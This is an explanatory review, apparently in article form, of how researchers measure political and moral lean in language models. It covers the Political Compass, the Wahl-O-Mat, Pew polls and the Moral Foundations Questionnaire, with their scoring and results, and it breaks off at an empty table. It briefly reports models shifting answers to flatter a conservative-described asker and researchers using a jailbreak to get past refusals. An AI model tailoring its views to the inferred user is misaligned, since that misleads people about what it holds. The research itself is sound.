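# Political and moral bias in large language models: what questionnaires and agent simulations measure

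## What is being measured, and how a language model answers a questionnaire

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Over the past few years, researchers have given the models political and moral questionnaires that pollsters and psychologists wrote for people, and most models have scored left of centre. Other researchers instead observe how a model behaves in a task, such as playing a senator or advising someone who has fallen out with a colleague. Both kinds of study are called research on political bias, but they measure different things and their results sometimes conflict.

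Political bias in chatbots matters partly because people ask them about politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports, from a survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, that about half of American adults use chatbots and 8% were using them for information about the 2026 elections. Of that 8%, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the same survey. When Verasight asked 1,000 adults a broader question for *Views on AI in elections* (2026), roughly 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so a large minority does at least occasionally. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues,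 2026) cites experiments in which talking to a model shifted people's political attitudes, in one case without anyone intending to persuade them.

The other reason is that researchers use models to stand in for human subjects. They describe a person to the model and ask how that person would answer a survey. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) produced 32 million such answers to compare ways of obtaining them. If a model's own leanings affect the answers it gives for the people it imitates, the survey results will be systematically skewed.

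### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the sequence so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. This process produces both whole essays and single-digit replies to survey questions, such as "4".

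A setting called temperature controls how the program picks each token. At temperature 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model computed. At any other temperature T, it first raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. This favours the likely tokens when T is below 1 and evens out the probabilities when T is above 1. In the limit as T approaches 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At ordinary settings, the same question can get a different answer on the next run even though the model hasn't changed.

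The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow one questionnaire item with another. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. Developers can also explicitly target politics at this stage. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rewards responses in training that come closer to a set of character traits. One trait listed in its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Post-training seems to affect questionnaire results. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues put the same political statements to base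 and post-trained models. The post-trained models generally answered further to the left, although the scores often changed with the wording of the prompt.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it begins to answer. It includes the question, any earlier conversation and often a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's first message. Anthropic uses its system prompt to ask for political balance and reports that this can make a substantial difference. Researchers often test a model through a programming interface that leaves those instructions out, so it may not behave quite like the chatbot the public uses.

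### One item, two ways of scoring it

A questionnaire item might read, "The government should build more public housing, even if taxes rise." In a forced-choice format, the researcher writes a prompt with this statement, five numbered options from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and an instruction to reply with only a number.

The first way to get a score is to sample answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this with tests of sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave the model each item separately, so that earlier items could not influence later ones, and worded the instructions strictly to reduce refusals. They ran everything five times at the model's default temperature, used a program to find the chosen number in each reply, and averaged the numbers for each item. If the housing item drew 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4, its score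 would be 4.0. The researcher then reverses the scores of any items on which agreement points the other way, and averages all the item scores to get the score for the test.

The second way is to read the probabilities without generating an answer at all. In the standard recipe, which appears in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), the prompt lists the options with a letter each and ends in "Answer:". The researcher looks up the probability of each option's label as the next token, throws away all other tokens, and rescales. With numbers in place of letters, the housing item might look like this (the figures are made up):

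| Option | Model's probability | Rescaled to sum to 1 | Same, at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2, disagree | 0.048 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3, neither | 0.096 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4, agree | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5, strongly agree | 0.240 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Multiplying each option by its rescaled probability and adding up gives 4.0 again. At temperature 0.5 the same model would average about 4.2.

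The two routes give the same result here because of the numbers in the example. Token probabilities can approximate how often each answer would appear over many identical queries, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes, but only if the first token is the answer. In the table, the five digits account for 0.80 of the probability. The other 0.20 belongs to words like "I" or "As", which may open a refusal. Sampling would produce a reply of that kind about one time in five, whereas rescaling removes it. According to *My Answer is C* (2024), first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what post-trained models go on to write, and sensitive topics are a particular concern because refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that when the first token and the written answer disagree, the written answer is more stable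 when the question is reworded. Ahnert and colleagues relabelled and reversed the answer options and checked whether the simulated respondents still gave the same answers. For the largest models, agreement was 0.74 with a forced choice and 0.27 with first-token probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Outsiders cannot see the probabilities for some commercial models, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* gives that reason for relying on GPT-5's written output.

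Another, looser method lets the model answer in free text, which a second program sorts into agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the sorting adds a new source of error. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of their data because the program's classifications had too low a confidence level.

### Default answers, characters and tasks

"The model's politics" can mean any of three things. One is the default answer, which a model gives when the researcher assigns it no character and tells it nothing about the user. This answer may not be the model's real opinion, since it is the output under one particular prompt and developers may have shaped it in post-training with exactly such questions in mind.

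A persona prompt asks the model to answer or act as a described person, such as a conservative from Ohio. If the model then gives conservative answers, it has followed the instruction, and its default lean is still unknown. A persona study can test how accurately the model simulates people. Ahnert and colleagues built their personas from real survey respondents, so they could check each simulated answer against the respondent's own.

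The remaining sense concerns what a model does in a task where nobody asks for its opinion. Jung and colleagues had models write reference letters for men and women, recommend Chicago neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and advise people on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. A model can show bias in the adjectives or neighbourhoods it chooses without stating a view. Some studies make the model an agent, meaning that it has a role, a situation and repeated turns in which to speak, choose or act. An agent usually has a persona as well, so its behaviour reflects both that character and the model's own tendencies.

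### Biased compared with what?

Suppose the model's default answer to the housing item averages 4.0, and that agreement is the left-wing answer. The model then leans left by one point relative to the scale's midpoint of 3. If the public in the country concerned also averages 4.0, because public housing is popular there, the model has no lean relative to the public. If voters of the main centre-left party average 4.6 and those of the main centre-right party average 3.4, the model is halfway between them. In another country, where the public averages 3.2, the same model with the same average answer would be 0.8 points to the left of the public.

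The middle of the scale is the easiest benchmark to use. The Political Compass Test, a 62-item online test that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, works this way. So does the measure of Faulborn and colleagues, which guards against a model that simply agrees with everything. For the statements belonging to one side, they take the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree:

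Bias(side) = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

where A, D and N count the agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers. The total is (Bias(right) − Bias(left)) / 2, which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 60 of 100 left-wing statements, disagrees with 20 and stays neutral on 20 has a left bias of 0.4. If it agrees with 30 right-wing statements, disagrees with 50 and is neutral on 20, its right bias is −0.2, and the total is −0.3. A model that says yes to every statement scores 1 on both sides and 0 overall. The zero point still depends on which statements the test includes, and a test full of popular left-wing proposals would make most of the public look biased too.

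Comparing the model with the general public avoids that problem, but ties the result to one country at one time. Researchers must also choose whether to compare averages or whole distributions. If half the public answers 3 and half answers 5, a model that always answers 4 matches the average but gives an answer nobody chose. Models can also be compared with political parties, whose votes are on public record. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with the votes that parties cast on 2,701 motions in the Netherlands, 10,584 in Norway and 2,480 in Spain. This method can show which party a model is closest to, but it can't settle which one would be appropriate. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that either the zero point of a political test or the spread of public opinion is "neutral".

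Equal treatment can be measured without assigning the model a political position. Anthropic tests it with 1,350 pairs of prompts that make matching requests from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy, and grades whether both replies show the same depth and engagement. The grader was a Claude model, which is a concern because Claude was also among the models tested, but GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. A model can pass this test and still answer 4 on the housing item, because the grade doesn't depend on which side the model would pick.

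Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how much readers on each side of an issue approve of a response. They first exclude any response that could gain approval from one side without losing any from the other, since otherwise a refusal that annoyed everyone equally would count as neutral. Of the remaining responses, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. In their study of 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, default responses from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not. When replies included one short paragraph from each side, the average gap fell below 5%.

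### Reliability, validity and rank correlation

A benchmark may not measure anything stable, or anything that matters outside the test. Psychologists use the term reliability for how far a test gives the same score when irrelevant details of it change. Jung and colleagues measured it as the share of answers that stayed the same after they rephrased an item, reversed the order of the options, or ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". They also had 150 Americans answer both versions of the rephrased items for comparison, since people are not perfectly consistent either.

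Convergent validity is how closely a test's scores track those of other tests that should, in theory, be related to it. For example, people who score high on racism tests tend to score high on sexism tests too, so if both tests work on models, their scores should also rise together there. Ecological validity is how well a test's scores match behaviour in the tasks the model is used for. If a sexism test has ecological validity, a model that endorses its sexist statements should also write more sexist reference letters. A test can be perfectly reliable, giving the same result every time, and still have no ecological validity.

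To check either kind of validity, Jung and colleagues treat each model as one respondent and compute Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the models by one score, rank them again by the other, and ask how well the two orders match. If no two models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and 0 means that knowing one order is no help in guessing the other. Take five models. If the second and third trade places between the two lists, and so do the fourth and fifth, ρ is 0.8. If the first falls to fourth, the third rises to first and the fourth to third, ρ is 0.3. With many models and bell-shaped scores there is a handy translation. Pick two models at random, and the one with the higher questionnaire score will also score higher on the task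 about 50% of the time at a correlation of 0, 60% at 0.3 and 80% at 0.8. A correlation of 0.3 is thus a real relationship and a poor guide to any particular model.

Small samples make all these results less certain. Jung and colleagues tested 17 models, and with a sample that small, chance alone would produce a correlation of nearly 0.5 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Their correlation between sexism and racism scores was 0.47, which is in the direction theory predicts but is not strong evidence by itself.

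A rank correlation also doesn't show how far left or right the models are. If every model leans left both on a questionnaire and in its essays, but the order of the models on one is unrelated to their order on the other, the correlation is about 0, even though the questionnaire correctly predicted the direction of every model's essays. With a correlation of 0.8, on the other hand, all the models might score as left-wing on the questionnaire and still write centrist essays.

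## Political questionnaires put to models as they come

To get a model's default answers on politics, researchers mostly use the Political Compass Test, the voting advice applications that many Europeans consult before elections, or opinion polls that record how each party's supporters answered. Most models come out left of centre on all three. However, the scores aren't interchangeable, and a model that answers at random can appear moderate on any of these instruments.

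### How the Political Compass turns answers into a position

The Political Compass has been online since 2001. Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree for each of its 62 propositions, with no neutral option. The website returns two scores, one on an economic axis from left (−10) to right (+10) and one on a social axis from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10).

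The publisher keeps the scoring formula secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 randomly completed answer sheets to the website and recorded the coordinates it returned. They used 322 of the sheets to work out how much each answer is worth. The resulting formula predicted the coordinates of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

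Eighteen propositions affect only the economic score and 43 only the social score. The remaining one, on whether a free market needs restrictions on multinationals that create monopolies, affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the score by 1.11 points on average for an economic item and 0.47 for a social one. The economic score therefore depends on fewer items, each with more weight, and a model's score can move by more than four points if it reverses its answers to four of them.

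Someone who answers at random moves the score left about as often as right, so many random answer sheets average out at (0, 0). Individual scores vary around that point, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis.

A model that gives the same answer to every item gets an economic score near zero, because agreement counts as left-wing on nine economic items and right-wing on the other nine. The social items split 12 to 31, which leaves 19 unbalanced. Each of these is worth about a quarter of a point when the answer is extreme, so a model that always gives the same extreme answer ends up more than four points from the centre on the social scale. Debevc and colleagues put a model that always picks the first option at about +4.36, which looks clearly authoritarian even though its answers may not depend on the propositions at all.

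To cancel such habits, they tested all four combinations of original and reversed option order and labels, and averaged the results. A model that only follows positions or labels then also lands at the centre, as a moderate model would. To find out which central scores were genuine, they calculated the share of items on which the model's most likely answer pointed towards the libertarian left. Guessing would give 0.50. Google's Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they tested, scored exactly 0.50 on both axes. It also chose one of the two "strongly" options on 79% of the economic items, so its central position on the Compass came from strong answers in no consistent direction rather than from moderate ones.

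### Voting advice applications

The best-known voting advice application in this research is Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections. The 2025 version has 38 statements, including one on continued military aid for Ukraine. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on each, and can give any statement double weight. The program then compares their answers with the parties' official positions.

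The official Wahl-O-Mat scoring rule, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applies to language models, gives two points for each thesis on which user and party have the same position, one when exactly one of them is neutral, and none when they are opposed. With 38 theses, the maximum is 76. If a model matches a party on 20 theses, differs by a neutral answer on 10 and opposes it on 8, it gets 50 points, or 66%. Kurtulus and Kruspe count only exact matches in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, so the same model would get 53%. Percentages from different Wahl-O-Mat studies can't be compared without checking which scoring rule each study used.

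Under the official rule, a model that stays neutral on every item scores 50% with any party that always takes a side, and a model that answers at random scores 50% with such a party on average. Agreement near 50% with every party therefore doesn't by itself show that a model holds centrist views.

The Wahl-O-Mat has no left–right axis of its own. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, made one by sharing out the seats of an imaginary Bundestag in proportion to the model's agreement with five parties. They gave the parties evenly spaced values in seating order: Die Linke −1, SPD −0.5, Greens 0, CDU/CSU 0.5 and AfD 1. The model's position is the average value of its seats. With agreement of 70%, 75%, 75%, 50% and 30%, the sum is

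(−70 − 37.5 + 0 + 25 + 30) / 300 = −0.175

or 17.5% to the left. Because every party gets some seats, even a strongly partisan model stays far from 100%. The seating order also makes the Greens the centre party, so a model that agrees mostly with them will look more moderate than most Germans would think it.

### Polls with known answers by party

Opinion polls make it possible to compare a model directly with voters. Santurkar and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) with questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Their measure is the distance between two distributions of answers: the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. Here is a made-up question about a carbon tax:

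| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Democrats | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Republicans | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Matching the Democrats means moving 0.1 of the model's distribution from "strongly favour" to "favour" and 0.1 from "oppose" to "strongly oppose", a distance of 0.2. The distance to the Republicans is easier to calculate from running totals, which are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 for the model and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the Republicans. The gaps add up to 1.3. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance on a four-point scale, puts the results between 0 and 1.

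The distance takes into account the spread of opinion, which a comparison of averages misses. A model that always answers "favour" almost matches the Democrats' average, yet its distance from them is 0.7. A model that answers at random, choosing each of the four options equally often, is 0.6 from the Democrats and 0.5 from the Republicans, so it again looks moderate.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, used American polling questions in a simpler way. They asked each question ten times and sorted the answers into pro-Democratic (D), pro-Republican (R) and neutral (N). Their score is

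(D − R) / (D + R + N) × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

where H is the entropy of the three shares, a measure of how scattered the answers are. A model that gives the Democratic answer all ten times scores 1. With seven Democratic answers, two neutral and one Republican, the first part is 0.6, the second is 0.27 and the score is only 0.16. That falls in the band the study labels centre-left, although the model took the Democratic side seven times in ten.

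### What the models score

Research on the subject began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Rozado (2024) recalls that the first political tests of it already found a left lean. Hartmann and colleagues (2023) reported pro-environmental, left-libertarian answers to voting advice applications, and Motoki and colleagues got a similar result from the Political Compass. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, ran the Compass 100 times on each of two OpenAI models from March 2023. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis, and GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73. GPT-4 used the "strongly" options for 3% of its answers, against 31% for GPT-3.5. Since the Compass gives those options more weight, some of the difference in scores may reflect milder wording rather than different politics.

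Those figures probably overstate the lean. Faulborn and colleagues object that the Compass has no published record of how it was developed or tested, and that it includes loaded and irrelevant statements, such as one about astrology. They gave 11 models both the Compass and items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They let the models answer mostly in free text and varied the wording. No model was clearly right-wing on either instrument. GPT-3.5 leaned noticeably left, but less on the World Values Survey than on the Compass, and GPT-4 was near the centre. Even the models furthest left were only about halfway to the end of the scale. The two instruments put any two models in the same order about 80% of the time on cultural questions and 85% on economic ones.

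The survey items alone can't explain GPT-4's central position, since the model scored about the same on the Compass statements in that study. The earlier score of −5.40 came from a slightly different version of the model and from forced choices, and question format can change the score a lot.

German results from 2025 show a clear order of parties. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, found average agreement of more than 75% with left-wing parties, less than 50% with the centre-right and about 30% with the right. Kurtulus and Kruspe put each thesis 100 times to GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's chat model and xAI's Grok 3 mini. These are the exact matches for two of them:

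| Party | GPT-3.5, German | GPT-3.5, English | DeepSeek, German | DeepSeek, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 84% | 58% | 63% | 39% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 76% | 55% | 71% | 42% |
| Die Linke (left) | 66% | 58% | 61% | 37% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 45% | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| FDP (economically liberal) | 45% | 34% | 29% | 26% |
| AfD (far right) | 26% | 11% | 26% | 11% |

A model guessing among three options would match a party about a third of the time, so both models agree with the AfD less often than chance. The German prompts raised agreement with every party. A political shift to the left or right would have raised some scores and lowered others, so the more likely cause is that the models gave fewer neutral or unusable answers. The order of the parties is more informative here than the percentages.

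The American results are more mixed. Of the 43 models in Peng and colleagues' study, released between April 2023 and September 2024, 41 gave enough valid answers for a score on the most divisive topics. Ten leaned left (above 0.4), 19 were centre-left and 12 were centre-right (from −0.4 to 0). The average was 0.23, and no model scored below −0.4. The typical model answered only two thirds of the questions, even after the researchers retried with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Closed commercial models answered just 45%, so their scores reflect only the questions they answered.

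*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 newer models, all available in late 2025. Each model took each of three online tests ten times: the Compass and two similar ones, SapplyValues and 8Values. On the Compass, 96.3% fell in the libertarian-left quarter. The three tests' economic scales agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, so the economic result doesn't depend on one website's choice of questions.

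The "libertarian" half is harder to interpret. The Compass social axis correlates at 0.03 with the SapplyValues authority scale and at 0.72 with cultural progressivism. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the axis measures progressive values more than attitudes to authority. But in their table, the axis also correlates at 0.74 with the 8Values authority scale. The two authority scales correlate with each other at −0.19, so the SapplyValues scale may be the outlier. Calling these models culturally progressive is safer than calling them opponents of state power.

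Other recent studies report similar results. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put the Compass, 25 items from a Pew typology and 1,540 Pew poll questions to six leading models. All six leaned left on all three, though their answers shifted when the prompt described the asker as a conservative. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* tested models on real parliamentary motions and found them left-leaning or centrist, with a bias against right-conservative parties.

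A model that leans left overall can still give right-wing answers on particular issues. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Compass statement that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support. Faulborn and colleagues compared this with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to see that everyone is provided for, which GPT-3.5 also agreed with. So it may have been agreeing with whatever statement it was given rather than expressing a conservative view of welfare. In the German test, GPT-3.5 matched the CDU/CSU on about 17 of the 38 theses, but the centre-left will have given the same answer on some of those. The firmest evidence is from Peng and colleagues, whose divisive topics were abortion, immigration, the presidential race and which party handles issues better. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored −0.39 across these topics, the most Republican result in the study.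 Most published results are averages over many issues, which makes a consistent right-wing lean on any single issue hard to detect.

### Larger models and different makers

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Exler and colleagues found that larger open models were further left on their Bundestag scale. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% to the left, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the largest averaged 22%. Language mattered less, with averages of 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English. Llama 3 models were about 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size.

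Debevc and colleagues saw the same trend within two model families. In Gemma 3, the share of economic items on which the model took the left-wing side rose from 0.50 at 1 billion parameters to 0.56 at 4 billion, 0.61 at 12 billion and 0.71 at 27 billion. In Alibaba's Qwen 3, it rose from 0.55 at 4 billion to 0.67 at 32 billion. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports a similar result from a different task, in which models judged the sentiment of text about politicians. The larger versions of Qwen and Llama were more negative towards right-wing and far-right politicians than the smaller versions were.

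By contrast, Peng and colleagues found no significant effect of size among open models, and Faulborn and colleagues saw little difference between smaller and larger members of the Llama and Falcon families. The contradiction may be smaller than it seems, because Peng and colleagues compared models from many makers, and other differences between those models could hide the effect of size. Faulborn and colleagues compared only a few sizes.

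Part of the size effect comes from competence, because a very small model can't answer the propositions consistently and so scores near the centre whatever its training has taught it. Competence probably doesn't explain the whole trend, though. Gemma 3 12B already follows instructions well enough to reach opposite ends of the economic axis when asked to play a Marxist or a believer in free markets, yet the 27B version still leans further left by default.

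The country where a model is made seems to have little effect on its political lean. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference in partisan lean between American models, European models and the rest, which were mostly Chinese. Exler and colleagues concluded the same after comparing DeepSeek R1 with the American model S1, which was 1.8 points further left. That comparison is weak because S1's developers built it by further training a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

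Models from the same company can also lean in different directions. In Peng and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.80, near the Democratic end, while its Gemma 2 models were at the Republican end. The later Gemma 3 models, except the smallest, lean left on the Compass.

xAI's Grok is the most frequent exception to the left lean, but it isn't a consistent one. Rozado, in *New results of state of the art LLMs*, found Grok 3 closer to the centre than its competitors on the average of four tests. According to a forum post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, one Grok release is the only model that hasn't scored left on both Compass axes. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test scored from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this wasn't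 significantly different from zero. Yet Grok 3 mini, answering the Wahl-O-Mat in English, matched the Greens on 66% of the theses, the SPD on 63% and the AfD on 11%.

### Where the lean comes from

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the left lean: the text that models learn from, post-training, the preferences of the people who rate answers during post-training, and company policy. These can all be partly true, but they predict different results. If the text is responsible, a base model should already lean left, whereas a lean caused by post-training should appear or grow between a base model and its post-trained version.

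*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites Ceron and colleagues (2025), who ran a left–right classifier over the English political content in pretraining and post-training data and found that most of it was left-leaning. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how much a given share of left-wing text changes a model's answers. Rozado also compared how warmly models write about public figures of the left and right. Base models favoured the same side as chat models, but more mildly.

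On questionnaires, though, the base models in Faulborn and colleagues' study showed hardly any lean, scoring around zero overall. The leftward shift after post-training appeared in all three open families they compared. This is the strongest evidence that post-training causes the lean, but base models are poor at answering questions. Their scores had wide margins of error, and one Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing with one introductory phrase and strongly right-wing with another. As with the smallest Gemma, a score near zero may mean only that the test failed to measure anything.

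Sakhawat and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with two Llama 3 models. They took the permitted answer with the highest probability, so the base model didn't have to produce a well-formed reply.

| Scale | 8B base | 8B post-trained | 70B base | 70B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, economic (negative = left) | −0.62 | −0.99 | −0.49 | −4.24 |
| Compass, social (negative = libertarian) | −4.62 | −1.33 | −4.31 | −2.72 |
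| SapplyValues, economic (negative = left) | −2.00 | −3.00 | 2.33 | −1.67 |
| SapplyValues, cultural (positive = progressive) | 0.00 | 2.19 | −3.12 | 2.81 |
| 8Values, economic (higher = left) | 41.0 | 62.2 | 50.6 | 66.0 |

Both models moved left economically on all three tests. On the Compass social axis they moved towards authority, which would suggest that post-training made them less libertarian, but the base scores on that axis may be unreliable. A model that gives the same extreme answer to all 62 propositions scores near zero economically and a little over four points from zero socially, in one direction or the other. Both base models score very close to such a point, so they may simply have preferred one option, in which case the apparent social shift is an artefact. This problem affects the Compass economic scores less, because the economic items balance, but with only two pairs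 of models the leftward shift is still suggestive at best.

Even if post-training causes the shift, the training data need not be political. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues report in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that further training changes Compass scores, but that politically rich data doesn't shift them differently from neutral data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* likewise found that training on data that looks harmless can change a model's ideology.

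Under the rater explanation, a model could pick up the views of mostly liberal raters because post-training rewards answers that people rate well. Debevc and colleagues call this the dominant explanation in the literature and trace it to Santurkar and colleagues, but it is also the least tested. A lean that appears after post-training doesn't show that the raters caused it, since the written examples, the company's rules or the training process itself could have the same effect. The obvious test is to train one copy of a base model on ratings from liberals and another on ratings from conservatives, then compare their default answers, but none of the studies above did this.

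Company policy can change a model's political lean. Rozado tested two specially trained models, Rightwing GPT and Leftwing GPT, and each wrote about public figures in line with its intended politics. So the technology doesn't force models to lean left. The effect of ordinary commercial policy is less clear. Kurtulus and Kruspe note that xAI's leadership has said it wants Grok to be less "woke". This fits Grok's more central scores on some tests but not its answers to the Wahl-O-Mat. Companies rarely publish their post-training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a lean was intended, tolerated or unnoticed.

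Post-training seems the most likely main source of the political lean that questionnaires measure, with a weaker lean already present in the pretraining text. How much each contributes is uncertain because the comparison depends on base models, which questionnaires measure least well.

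## Moral questionnaires put to models as they come

Respondents to moral questionnaires rate how much weight they give to things like suffering, loyalty or respect for authority when they judge right and wrong. Few of the questions concern policy, but people's answers correlate with their political views, so researchers also use these questionnaires to look for a political lean in language models. Recent models tend to answer more like American liberals than like conservatives, though the earliest study found the opposite. Training unrelated to politics could also produce the recent models' answers.

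### Moral foundations theory

The best-known of these questionnaires comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists have developed since 2004. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong mainly by a few distinct kinds of quick intuition, called foundations. The original five are care (a dislike of others' suffering), fairness (justice and rights), loyalty (standing by one's group), authority (respect for leaders and traditions) and purity, sometimes called sanctity (disgust, and the sense that some things are sacred). Later versions often add liberty (resentment of being dominated).

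In 2009, Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek compared how liberals and conservatives weight the five moral foundations. As Kirgis (2025) explains in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, liberals gave more weight to the "individualising" foundations of care and fairness. Conservatives weighted all five more equally, including the "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. A flat profile that still gives weight to care is therefore a conservative one.

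Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) argue in *Ideology Justifies Morality* that people's political beliefs predict their moral foundations. Someone might side with a party first and later come to stress the moral considerations its supporters stress. The usual reading is that moral intuitions come first and draw people towards one political side. Both accounts predict the same correlation between morals and politics, but if Hatemi and colleagues are right, a person's moral profile results from their politics and doesn't explain it.

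Other psychologists doubt that there are several foundations at all. Schein and Gray (2018) hold that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm.

### The questionnaire, item by item

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 32 items in two parts, which Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) reprint in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant 16 considerations are to right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second, they rate their agreement with 16 statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each foundation has three items in each part, and its score is the average of the six answers. Here is authority, with the items shortened and the answers made up:

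| Item | Part | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone showed a lack of respect for authority | Relevance | 3 |
| Someone conformed to society's traditions | Relevance | 1 |
| An action caused chaos or disorder | Relevance | 4 |
| All children need to learn respect for authority | Agreement | 4 |
| Men and women have different roles in society | Agreement | 1 |
| As a soldier, I would obey orders I disagreed with | Agreement | 1 |

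The answers add up to 14, so the authority score is 14/6, or 2.3. This score means little without the respondent's other scores or other people's authority scores for comparison. If the respondent also had a care score of 4.2, they would look like a liberal.

The two remaining items check for attention. An attentive person gives a low answer when asked whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong, and a high answer when asked whether it is better to do good than bad. A model that always picks the same number fails one of them.

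Some of the scored items are political. The fairness score includes a statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing, and the authority score includes one about men's and women's roles. Part of the correlation with politics is therefore built into the questionnaire. Other items fit a language model badly. For example, a model has no country, so a low rating on the item about pride in one's country's history may reflect this rather than a lack of loyalty.

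Atari and colleagues published a second version, the MFQ-2, in 2023. Respondents rate how well each of its 36 statements describes them, from 1 to 5. The main change is that fairness is split into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations with six statements each: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) mistakenly lists fairness and liberty as foundations in its methods section, but the items in its appendix follow Atari's six. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), which put the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, also follows these six.

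Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality matters for politics because a socialist and a believer in free markets could both score 4 on the old fairness scale and then get opposite results on the new ones. The equality items include the claim that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality item is the claim that hard workers should end up with more.

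### What the models' profiles look like

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original MFQ to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They put each question to the model 50 times, took the most common answer and scored the result like a person's. They then added up the differences between the model's five scores and the average scores of a human group. A total of 5 would mean that the model was off by one point per foundation. These are the distances from the anonymous internet users in the 2009 study:

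| Model | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
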